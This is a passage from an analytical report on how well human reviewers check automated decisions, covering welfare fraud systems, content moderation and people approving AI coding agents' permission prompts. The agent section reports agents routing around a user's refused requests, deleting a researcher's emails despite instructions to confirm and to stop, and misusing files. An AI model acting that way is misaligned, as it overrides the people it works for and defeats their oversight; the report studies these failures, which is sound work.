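An overall agreement rate can hide differences between reviewers. Eticas writes at one point that 95% of police officers chose not to alter the score, but the underlying figure is a share of cases. It could mean that every officer raises one score in 20, or that a few officers raise many and the rest raise none. Comparing reviewers can also help estimate the error rate. Suppose the benefits office assigns cases at random, and two reviewers handle 1,000 each. One overrides 40 and the other overrides two. A senior caseworker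 rechecks the 40 and finds that 35 were wrong. The second reviewer's cases probably contained at least about 35 errors too, of which she caught at most two. The office can estimate this by rechecking 40 cases instead of 2,000. The comparison fails, however, if the office gives the hard cases to its best staff.

Reviewers who are paying attention should override more often where the software is more likely to be wrong. VioGén's cut-off points offer a possible test. In an earlier version of the form, scores up to 21.886 counted as low risk and scores above that, up to 34.715, as medium. Women who scored 10 and 21.8 were both rated low, but one more small detail would have moved the woman who scored 21.8 to medium. Officers who weighed the facts themselves should have raised her rating more often. If they raised both ratings equally often, their overrides had little to do with the danger the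 form was measuring. The equivalent test in the benefits office would compare claimants who have common names with those who have rare ones.

The Catalan figures show that a reviewer can challenge many recommendations of one kind without much effect on the overall agreement rate. Reviewers may also find it safer to disagree in one direction. A prison official who overrules a high rating may be blamed if the prisoner reoffends, whereas it is hard to prove that a prisoner kept inside would have stayed out of trouble. An auditor should therefore report separate agreement rates for recommendations to grant something and recommendations to refuse it, and note any direction in which the rules forbid an override.

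If an update makes the software worse and reviewers override it no more often than before, they are probably missing the new errors. If the software becomes more cautious, reviewers should raise its ratings less often. Between 2015 and 2021, the share of VioGén's active cases at the negligible level fell from 68% to 45%, and the share at medium risk rose from under 6% to 12%. Officers who applied a consistent standard would have had less reason to raise levels by the end of that period, unless the cases had also become more serious. Yet the reported agreement rate was about 95% in both 2014 and 2024. Either officers raised the same share of levels regardless of how the software rated people, or officials were repeating an old number.

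A change in workload is a better test, because giving officers more cases does not make the software more accurate. Eticas cites research by Estévez Mendoza, who observed that officers relied more on the automatic level when the Covid-19 pandemic added to their work. The comparison is imperfect because the pandemic may also have changed the kinds of violence women reported. It is still stronger evidence of inattention than the 95% figure alone.

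## Errors that human approval let through in welfare and content moderation

An agreement rate does not measure how many accepted recommendations were wrong. An organisation can find out by reviewing old decisions, as Michigan did after its unemployment agency accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. The agency published separate results for accusations that staff had handled and those that software had made alone.

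### Michigan's fraud findings, with and without staff

The software, MiDAS, compared what unemployment claimants reported with what their employers reported. Northern Express described the case of a woman with a part-time job who was paid every two weeks and reported half of her pay for each week. Her employer reported what she had earned in each week. The figures did not match, so MiDAS classified the mismatch as fraud, and she needed a year and a half to clear her name.

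Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let MiDAS issue many fraud findings without human review. The best-known error rate, 93%, comes from the state's recheck of some of these cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The Associated Press (2017) reported that this rate applied to more than 20,000 cases handled solely by computer. The agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gave a somewhat lower final rate.

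| Who made the fraud finding | Findings rechecked | Share reversed | Number reversed (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| MiDAS, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The recheck covered only people whom the agency had penalised for fraud, so it can't establish what share of the errors the investigators caught. That share depends on how many people the investigators cleared, and the recheck left those people out.

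The table is consistent with investigators catching 86% of false accusations or none, depending on which cases the agency sent them. If those cases were originally as bad as the others, 85 of every 100 accusations were false before review. Among the accusations that investigators approved, 44 of every 100 were false, or about 12 for every 15 sound ones. If they approved every sound accusation, they must have stopped about 73 of every 85 false ones, or 86%. But if the agency sent them stronger cases, of which only 44% were wrong to begin with, they could have produced the same table by approving everything.

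The agency's announcements of the results do not include the number of people the investigators cleared. For the catch rate to be 86%, the investigators would have had to clear roughly 62,000 cases, nearly as many as the total fraud findings in the table. That seems high, so the true figure is probably lower, but the published numbers are not enough to narrow it much further.

The two groups probably differed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) says that the cases with staff involvement also included contact with the claimant. An innocent person who gets a phone call can explain a mismatch, which would be a real benefit of the human step. But people who answer the phone may also differ from people who don't. The boundary between the groups is also unclear. In May 2017 the agency counted about 28,000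 cases with "some level of staff involvement", and in August it counted 22,589 that had gone to an investigator.

The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. The 85% is therefore the error rate for fraud accusations, and the error rate for the underlying overpayments was lower. The agency still had to refund more than $20.8 million.

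An interim count explains what the staff had missed. By May 2017 the agency had rechecked 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 6,872. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) lists the reasons:

- In 72% of the reversals, the agency had spread a claimant's wages evenly over a three-month quarter and concluded that she had worked in weeks when she claimed benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this.
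- In 15%, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new.
- In 7.5%, it already held the relevant information, but this had arrived after the decision.
- In 5%, there had been no overpayment, so there could be no fraud.
- In the remaining 0.5%, the state's hearing system had sent the case back.

Most of these errors came from a rule that both the staff and the software followed. An investigator who accepted the agency's averaging method would have approved the finding however long the review took. In another 22.5% of the reversals, the decisive information was not in the file. A careful reader working within the agency's rules could most easily have caught the 5% with no overpayment, about 340 cases or roughly 2% of those rechecked. Some of the averaging reversals may have involved real fraud, because the agency reversed these cases unless an employer supplied weekly figures, which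 employers were often reluctant to do.

### What Dutch staff saw when a model picked a family

In the Netherlands, staff did examine the files, but they could not see why a file had been selected for review. The benefits office of the Dutch tax authority paid housing and childcare benefits monthly. From April 2013 to November 2019, a risk model gave each pending decision a score between 0 and 1 before the payment went out. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. The office sent its staff as many of the highest-scoring new applications and changes as they had time to check.

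In its *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), the Dutch finance ministry told parliament that staff knew neither an application's risk score nor why it had been selected. They compared the application with the legal requirements and asked the family for documents if something looked wrong. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) agrees that officials got no explanation for a high score and concludes that there was no meaningful human oversight. The ministry stresses that staff always decided by hand whether someone was entitled to a benefit, and that the model never did. A document from the Eerste Kamer (2024), the Dutch senate, gives the same account.

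Hiding the score removes one route to automation bias, because an official can't defer to a number she never sees. But it also hid the model's most serious defect, which was that not having Dutch nationality raised a person's score. The office dropped this factor for childcare benefit in October 2018 and for housing benefit after April 2019. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) judged the use of this factor discriminatory and, in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), fined the finance minister €2.75 million over the office's handling of personal data.

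Suppose two families, one Dutch and one foreign, have each failed to pay a small part of their childcare costs. The model selects only the foreign family for review, and an official correctly finds the missing payment. However carefully she checks that file, she can't learn from it that the office is treating the two families differently. She also can't undo the delay caused by the review. The office withheld payment until she had finished, and new applicants sometimes waited months.

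The outcomes do not look like rubber-stamping. PwC's *Onderzoek gebruik risicoscores van het risicoclassificatiemodel* (2023) found that the office sent more than 90,000 applications for manual checks between 2014 and 2019 because of a high risk score. Staff lowered the benefit in two-thirds of them and raised it in 6%, leaving about a quarter unchanged.

The model was not necessarily right two times in three, though. According to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Kamerbrief inzake Voorstel van het lid Alkaya (SP)* (2021), until October 2019 the office applied the law so strictly that a missing document or a small unpaid contribution could cost a family the entire benefit. The ministry also admits that the office wrongly cut benefits after failing to record documents properly. These decisions then became training examples of incorrect applications, so if the office lost a family's papers and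 cut its benefit, the model learned to flag similar families. The office also fed in some randomly selected applications, which would have weakened this effect without removing it.

The model was only one part of the childcare benefits scandal. A separate anti-fraud team investigated childcare providers and then the parents who used them. The ministry says the team identified those parents without the model, but PwC found that officials opened three of the team's investigations partly because of the risk scores of 139 people.

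### Robodebt and the checks it removed

Staff applied a bad rule in Michigan and a harsh one in the Netherlands, whereas Australia's Robodebt scheme removed most of the staff. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

Before Robodebt, the welfare department compared the income people had declared with what their employers had told the tax office. It chose about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the person and, if that didn't resolve the discrepancy, required the employer to say what it had paid and when. The department could claim a debt only after these checks.

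Under the new scheme, the department planned to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. It sent people a letter telling them to explain the discrepancy online, and deliberately left out the compliance division's phone number. If someone didn't reply, or couldn't produce payslips that might be five years old, the software spread the income their employer had reported evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year. It then raised a debt for each fortnight when this average was too high for the benefit paid.

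Averaging a person's annual income across fortnights can create a false debt. Suppose a woman earns A$13,000 in the first 13 fortnights of a year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other 13, correctly declaring that she earns nothing. Averaging gives her an income of A$500 in all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have under-reported her income 13 times, and the department asks for money back. She owes nothing, because Australian law based entitlement on what a person earned in each fortnight.

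By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. The department could have expected this, since only about 40% of people made contact during the 2015 trials.

In those 2015 trials, the department also ran a manual version of the scheme, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the employer's total if the person didn't respond. Having an official approve each debt would therefore have changed little for the people affected, as long as she had to accept the average. Their protection had come from the earlier work of reading the file and asking the employer. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Commission's finding that removing the human element was a key factor in the harm, which is consistent with the trials if the human element means those enquiries.

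Successful appeals did not stop the scheme either. The administrative tribunal repeatedly set debts aside because an average could not prove what someone had earned. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, which made them easier to ignore. When a woman named Masterton took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on the method. The department had known of the problem from the start, because lawyers at the social services department had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be lawful.

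The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that such figures could not establish a debt without further evidence. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, victims received about A$112 million more in 2022 under a first settlement, and the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in June 2026. SBS reported that about 125,000 people registered for a share. Services Australia expects the administrators to make the first fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

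The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including several on automated decisions. It asked the government to give people a clear way to seek review, explain the process in plain language and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. It also suggested a body to audit such systems. Its recommendations on automation don't require an official to approve each decision. This fits the scheme's history, because an outside expert who read the averaging rule would have seen the central mistake.

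### Moderators who confirm a flag

Content moderators also approve software's recommendations, and Wagner reported that they spend a few seconds on each item. That may be enough time to judge a nude photograph or a slur, but is much less likely to be enough when the meaning of a picture depends on why someone took it.

The New York Times reported in 2022 that a father in San Francisco had photographed his young son's swollen groin for a doctor to see before a video appointment. Google's software flagged the photos as child sexual abuse material, and a human reviewer at Google confirmed the flag. Google closed the father's account and reported him. The police investigated and found that he had committed no crime, but Google refused to restore the account. The company said its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the pictures.

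That reply suggests that somebody looked at the photos and thought about them, so the approval may not have been nominal in general. The same reviewer might well have rejected a flag on a picture of a sunburnt arm. But the image didn't show the facts that would have cleared the father, such as the appointment and the doctor's request. The police could ask for those facts. If Google's reviewers had only the photos and the account to go on, they would have confirmed the flag on any medical picture that looked like this one.

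People who lose a post or an account can appeal, and users of YouTube and Meta's platforms dispute whether a person reads those appeals. The EU's Digital Services Act forbids platforms from deciding appeals solely by automated means. A moderator can recheck a single picture in two minutes, so a refusal that arrives that quickly doesn't prove that software alone decided. To settle the matter, a platform would have to disclose whether a person opened the appeal and what that person could see.

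The same law lets users take a dispute to an independent body. One of the largest is Appeals Centre Europe, in Dublin, which covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). The centre's decisions do not bind the platforms. From November 2024 to August 2025, it received nearly 10,000 disputes and could consider about 3,300 of them. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported that the centre ruled for the user in more than three-quarters of its first 1,500 or so decisions.

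That figure overstates how often the centre judged a platform to be wrong, because about two-thirds of the rulings for users were default decisions, which the centre made without reviewing the content. In round numbers, the centre made 1,500 decisions and found for users in 1,125, about 750 of them by default. If it reviewed the content in all of the remaining 750 cases, it disagreed with the platform in 375, or half.

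Appeals Centre Europe reported that in its second year, from April 2025 to March 2026, it received more than 24,000 disputes and disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could review the content. Some of these disputes came from people who wanted a post removed. Euronews reported that the centre overturned 70% of 1,400 decisions to leave up content that users had reported as hate speech. By the centre's standard, then, platforms wrongly left some posts up as well as wrongly deleting others.

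These rates combine decisions that software made alone with decisions a moderator approved. A platform could have a high reversal rate in either group, so the combined rates don't measure how well moderators check software. Michigan's figures are more informative because the state separated the two groups.

### What a reversal rate leaves out

The larger difficulty is that few people appeal. The patients suing UnitedHealth allege that nH Predict, the algorithm that projects nursing home stays, has a 90% error rate. They base this on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

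Take 100,000 denials. If 0.2% of the patients appeal and 90% of those win, there are 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody has rechecked the other 99,800 denials. If all of them were right, the insurer was wrong in 0.18% of cases. If all of them were wrong, it was wrong in 99.98%. In general, if *a* is the share of people who appeal and *w* the share of appeals that succeed, then

*a* × *w* ≤ share of denials that are wrong ≤ *a* × *w* + (1 − *a*)

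provided that every successful appeal corrects a real error and every failed one confirms a sound denial. With so few appeals, the 90% hardly narrows the range at all. It could be the true error rate, but the appeals can't establish that.

Even with more appeals, the share of denials that were wrong can remain highly uncertain. If 5% of patients contested Cigna's PxDx denials, as the company estimated, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals. If Cigna reversed 90% of those appealed denials, the share of all 300,000 that were wrong could be anywhere from 4.5% to 99.5%.

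Michigan's fraud cases give a reason to doubt that patients who don't appeal a denial mostly lack good grounds. Fewer than 5,000 of those cases, about 7%, went through appeals. When the agency rechecked the nearly 63,000 findings that people had not appealed, it reversed about 70% of them. In the year to September 2016, the state's administrative judges reversed or changed 41% of the agency's decisions, though the comparison is loose because that figure covers all kinds of decisions, not only fraud. Some of the people who did not appeal may not have understood the accusation, or may have thought they had no chance.

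European moderation figures have the same gap on a larger scale. Pingen reports in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* that users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures, and that the platforms reversed about 30%, leaving roughly 115 million in place. Out-of-court bodies reviewed just over 1,800 cases and overturned 52% of those they resolved. Even if all of these cases had first gone through an unsuccessful internal appeal, they would represent only about one in 64,000 such appeals. The 52% could easily be due to persistent users with unusual cases.

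A successful appeal may also rest on evidence the first reviewer never had. Michigan's agency notes that hearings often bring out facts it had not been given. When a nursing home sends an insurer new notes about a patient's fall, the insurer may reverse a denial that was reasonable on the earlier file. The denial was still wrong for the patient, but the reversal is poor evidence that the doctor who signed it wasn't paying attention. A failed appeal can be just as misleading if the second reviewer applies the same faulty rule as the first.

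The insurers could measure the error rate by having independent doctors recheck a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed. To learn what share of wrong recommendations their own doctors catch, they would also need the recommendations those doctors refused to sign, which don't appear in appeals records.

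## How people approve the actions of AI agents

The evidence on AI agents is more direct than that from insurance or welfare, because two studies in 2026 deliberately showed people actions they had reason to refuse. Professional testers refused about one dangerous command in seven. People without software backgrounds refused about six in ten actions that went beyond what they had asked for.

### What a permission prompt shows

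A coding agent uses a language model to write and run software on someone's computer. The user gives it a task, such as fixing a bug, and it reads files, edits them and runs commands until it finishes, which can take hundreds of steps. Before some steps, it displays a permission prompt with the proposed action, often a line of code, and the user allows or denies it. The user therefore acts as the reviewer but, unlike a caseworker or an insurer's doctor, has also set the task and may lose their own files if it goes wrong.

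*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asked it to replace one word in one file. The approval prompt showed a dense script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. One option was to allow the script and never be asked again about "sed -i", a command that edits files in place. A user who chose that option to save time would have given up the chance to check later edits of this kind.

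Short commands can be just as hard to judge. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it executes whatever the file setup.py contains. The approval prompt looks the same whether that file installs a library or deletes the user's documents, so a user who reads only the prompt cannot tell which will happen, and their approval is nominal in this respect. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in products now on sale show a raw command on a single line, which gives the user much less information than a written plan or a display of the proposed edits.

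Zhong and colleagues also collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, or of flaws that could let them do so. They judged that the way users reviewed the agent's actions contributed to 105 of these. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt contained too little information (some cases involved both). People rarely post about uneventful sessions, so the reports can't show how often approval fails. They do suggest that more of the trouble comes from users turning prompts off than from misunderstanding them.

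### Why users reject plans more often than commands

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission prompts. It warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company infers that many users approve prompts by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

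The approval rate alone doesn't support that inference, for the same reason that 95% agreement doesn't show that Spanish police officers ignore the facts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use its models, found that only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible. That figure comes from different data than the approval rate, and a reversible action can still be a mistake. But if harmful commands are anywhere near that rare, careful users would also approve nearly everything.

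The 97% approval rate also leaves out decisions that users no longer make. By June 2026, about half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed, so they don't affect the approval rate. The users who still answer prompts may be more cautious than the others.

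Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely than commands. They may well do so, since a plan is written in ordinary language and arrives before the user has settled into clicking. However, a plan also contains more to object to. Suppose that users object to each step of a plan 3% of the time, as often as they reject single commands, and reject the plan if they object to any step. The share of plans they reject is then

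1 − 0.97^*n*

where *n* is the number of steps. For a plan with 16 steps this comes to 39%, with no extra care at all. Real plans vary in length and users don't judge each step separately, so this is only an illustration. A user may also reject a sound plan because they would prefer a different approach. The contrast does show that the same people are willing to refuse an agent, which rules out the idea that they approve whatever it proposes.

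### One dangerous command in each session

To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers were told they were taking part in a coding study. They worked with the agent in a test environment and answered its permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what.

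People refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The result for long sessions is worse than it looks once refusals of harmless commands are considered. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, but ordinary Claude Code users reject 3% of all prompts. If the testers' rate was similar, they were clearly telling some dangerous commands from safe ones early in a session, but had almost stopped doing so after 50 prompts.

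The article doesn't say whether the dangerous command was swapped in at a random moment. If it wasn't, part of that decline may have come from differences between the testers who saw the command late and the rest, such as how fast they worked. Each tester also saw only one such command, so the study can't show how much individual catch rates varied.

The testers had less to lose than a developer normally does. They were not working on their own code, and a command that would be catastrophic on a company's servers may seem unimportant in a study environment. But people who know they are being evaluated have a reason to be careful. The article gives no examples of the commands, so readers can't judge how obvious the danger was.

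Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the experiment to explain why it was replacing most approval prompts with an automated check, which caught 89% of the same commands. But in March it had said that the check could not replace careful human review of important production systems, and it still advises users to review changes to such systems themselves.

Anthropic examined sessions from real projects in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among the flagged sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. This figure can't be used to estimate how often users catch harmful actions, because the company selected sessions that already looked suspicious and a language model graded the harm. It does show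 that people with something to lose also fail to stop serious errors.

### Eighteen actions in plain language

The second study used everyday tasks instead of code. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people who did not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its tasks and seven went beyond them. Thirty-four of the participants had to allow or deny every action, each described in a short phrase such as "Read your private messages".

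Together, these 34 people made 238 decisions about out-of-scope actions and approved 96 (40.3%), a catch rate of about 60%. They refused only about 6% of the necessary actions, so they were plainly distinguishing between the two kinds. They decided quickly, averaging 142 seconds for all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds per decision.

| Out-of-scope action | Approved by |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 (88.2%) |
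| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 (35.3%) |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 of 34 (35.3%) |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 (35.3%) |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 (35.3%) |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32.4%) |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 of 34 (20.6%) |

The airport call raises the average considerably. Without it, participants approved 32% of the out-of-scope actions. Many of them probably thought the call was a good idea, so approving it does not necessarily mean they missed anything. Yan separates the two standards because an action can go beyond the task and still be something the user is happy to allow.

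Before the simulated day began, all participants in the study said whether an assistant should do various things automatically, ask first or never do them. Another group, of 35 participants, then set standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. In 56 of these prompts, the assistant proposed an out-of-scope action of a kind that the participant had earlier said it should never take. Participants approved 24 of these actions. Some may have changed their minds on seeing the particular case, but these approvals are harder to explain as a simple preference for helpful extras.

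This group saw fewer prompts than the people who had to decide on all 18 actions, but approved a higher share of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about (67%). The two rates are not quite comparable, because this group was asked only about the actions that their own rules sent to them. Yan could not establish why they approved more. Participants in every group said they felt in control, so a user's sense of control is poor evidence that their approval is effective.

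### Why one group caught more than the other

The catch rate in one study is more than four times the rate in the other, but the studies differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to any one difference.

| | Professional testers | People without software backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 1,053 | 34 |
| Their main activity | Working on a coding task | Deciding what the assistant may do |
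| What the prompt showed | A command | A plain description of the action |
| Actions to refuse | One in each session | 7 of 18 |
| Why they should refuse | The command was clearly dangerous | The action went beyond the request |
| Share refused | 13.6% | 59.7% |

Fatigue accounts for only a small part of the gap. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, before they had answered many prompts, still far below 60%.

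The difference in wording is a more promising explanation. A user who reads "Permanently delete an old work timesheet" knows what will happen, whereas a user who sees a command has to work it out. But professional testers should be able to recognise a clearly dangerous command if they read it, so many of them probably didn't read it. They had a coding task to do, and each prompt interrupted it, while the people supervising the simulated assistant had nothing else to do.

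Yan's participants also had more warning. The preliminary questions described an assistant that bought things, posted updates and read private messages without being asked, which told them what kind of behaviour to look for. More than a third of their prompts then involved such an action. The testers had no such hint and met only one dangerous command in a session that could run past 50 prompts. People may be worse at noticing errors when errors are rare.

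Real use of coding agents is more like the testers' situation, since developers are in the middle of a task and see terse commands, few of them dangerous. The 13.6% figure is therefore probably the better guide to how developers behave, though not to what people are capable of. Neither study put the participants' own money or files at risk. An experiment could measure how much the wording matters by showing the same dangerous action to some people as a command and to others as a sentence.

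### What developers say they do

Developers who carefully review the code an agent writes may still give only nominal approval to the actions it takes while writing it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, and the difference was not statistically significant.

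Some approval without close review is sensible, since a familiar command may not need it. Developers were least likely to approve requests this way when an agent asked to read passwords and other secrets, but 21% said they often did. The figure was 36% for requests to access the internet and other outside services.

Knowing the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Wu and colleagues still found a difference after they allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands, without close review. The survey can't show whether inspecting the changes made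 these developers more careful or whether they were already more careful.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures probably overstate how careful users are, as people tend to exaggerate their own diligence, and the testers' results suggest that far fewer than half of users would stop a dangerous command.

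The answers also suggest that people check some requests more carefully than others. About three-quarters said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. This is reasonable when dangerous requests look dangerous, but it fails with a command like "python3 setup.py", which doesn't show what it will do. Interviewees said that deadlines and repetition made them less careful. One said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

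Refusing a request doesn't always stop an agent from trying to do the same thing another way. One interviewee had turned down several requests from Codex while fixing a bug. Codex eventually stopped asking but carried on with the task, and he felt that it had found a way around his refusals. Salerno and colleagues note that agents are designed to look for another route when a user denies a request, and the new route may be acceptable. But a logged denial doesn't show that the user prevented the outcome they objected to.

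### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Some users may have switched from approving an agent's actions to interrupting it when they see a problem. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

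Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee agents but now do so differently, by letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, a low rejection rate on approval prompts would understate their influence on the outcome.

The reasons for interrupting weaken this argument. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%). Another 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had already got enough help. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Experienced users may also set longer and harder tasks, which give them more occasions to interrupt. Their higher interruption rate shows that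 they monitor the agent, but mostly for poor work rather than for dangerous actions.

An interruption can also come too late. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting emails from her real inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop. A user can correct a misunderstood bug fix halfway through, but an email or a leaked password may be gone within a second. For actions like these, the decision beforehand matters most, and experienced users skip it more often.

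### Approving AI-written code changes

Developers have a second chance to catch an agent's mistakes when it submits finished code. On GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, a proposed change is called a pull request, and someone with authority over the project decides whether to merge it. This review is less hurried than answering a permission prompt and leaves a public record, so researchers can compare how people treat agents' changes with how they treat other people's.

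*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests. Much of that share reflects the kind of project that uses agents, so it is not clear evidence of neglect. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of the agent-written ones had no recorded review, compared with 35% of those written by people.

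Many of the reviewers were AI agents. Among the reviewed pull requests in these projects, people alone reviewed 8% of the agent-written ones and 25% of the human-written ones. When mixed reviews by people and agents are included, however, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of all agent-written pull requests and 31% of human-written ones. About a quarter of people's comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix an error, compared with fewer than 2% on human-written changes.

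Other studies of GitHub disagree about how much attention agent-written code gets. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the average project merges 34.5% of its agent-written changes with no human review, against 30.5% of its human-written ones. It also finds that agent-written changes merge several times faster and are more often reviewed only by their own author, who may not be an independent check. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that changes from four of the five agents studied drew more comments than human-written ones, even though they merged faster. It suggests that agents' changes may be smaller in scope and so quicker to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code.

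More comments don't necessarily mean closer checking, since other agents write some of them and extra rounds may only mean that the first version was poor. A missing review doesn't prove that nobody looked, because a developer can read a change on their own screen and merge it without writing anything. Duma and colleagues, however, had to count even a bare "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as a human review. Half of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues admitted they sometimes approved agent-written code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. On GitHub, such an approval can look the same as one from a developer who checked every line.

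## Whether better conditions make reviewers catch more

Wagner would expect the testers who approved dangerous commands to do better with more time and information, but Green doubts that such changes generally help. Experiments on rare targets and on radiologists give Green's view considerable support. However, staff at a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania often did not follow a risk score when it was wrong.

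### Why people miss rare errors

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for targets in simulated baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the scans contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) cites these rates and lists later studies that found the same pattern with road hazards, skin lesions and mammograms. A reviewer whose software is usually right has a similar job, because the wrong recommendations are the rare targets.

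Some of these misses happen because people press the wrong button. According to *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), people who seldom see a target start answering very quickly, and they often catch their own mistakes if they can correct their last answer. An undo button might therefore help in a benefits office, but it would not be enough, because people still missed cancers when Kunar and colleagues offered one in their mammogram experiments.

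*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that when targets are rare, people are much less willing to report one, but there is no consistent effect on their ability to recognise one. Radiologists and airport screeners did not differ significantly from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average may be exaggerated.

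Psychologists separate willingness from ability with signal detection theory. Applied to a reviewer, its standard formulas are

catch rate = Φ(*d*/2 − *k*)

false override rate = Φ(−*d*/2 − *k*)

where *d* is how well the reviewer can tell wrong recommendations from right ones, *k* is how much evidence she wants before she objects, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. Suppose *d* is 2.95. With *k* at 0, she catches 93% of errors and wrongly rejects 7% of sound recommendations. If she raises *k* to 0.95, she catches 70% and wrongly rejects 0.8%. Her misses have gone from 7% to 30%, as in the baggage experiment, although her eyesight and judgement are as good as before.

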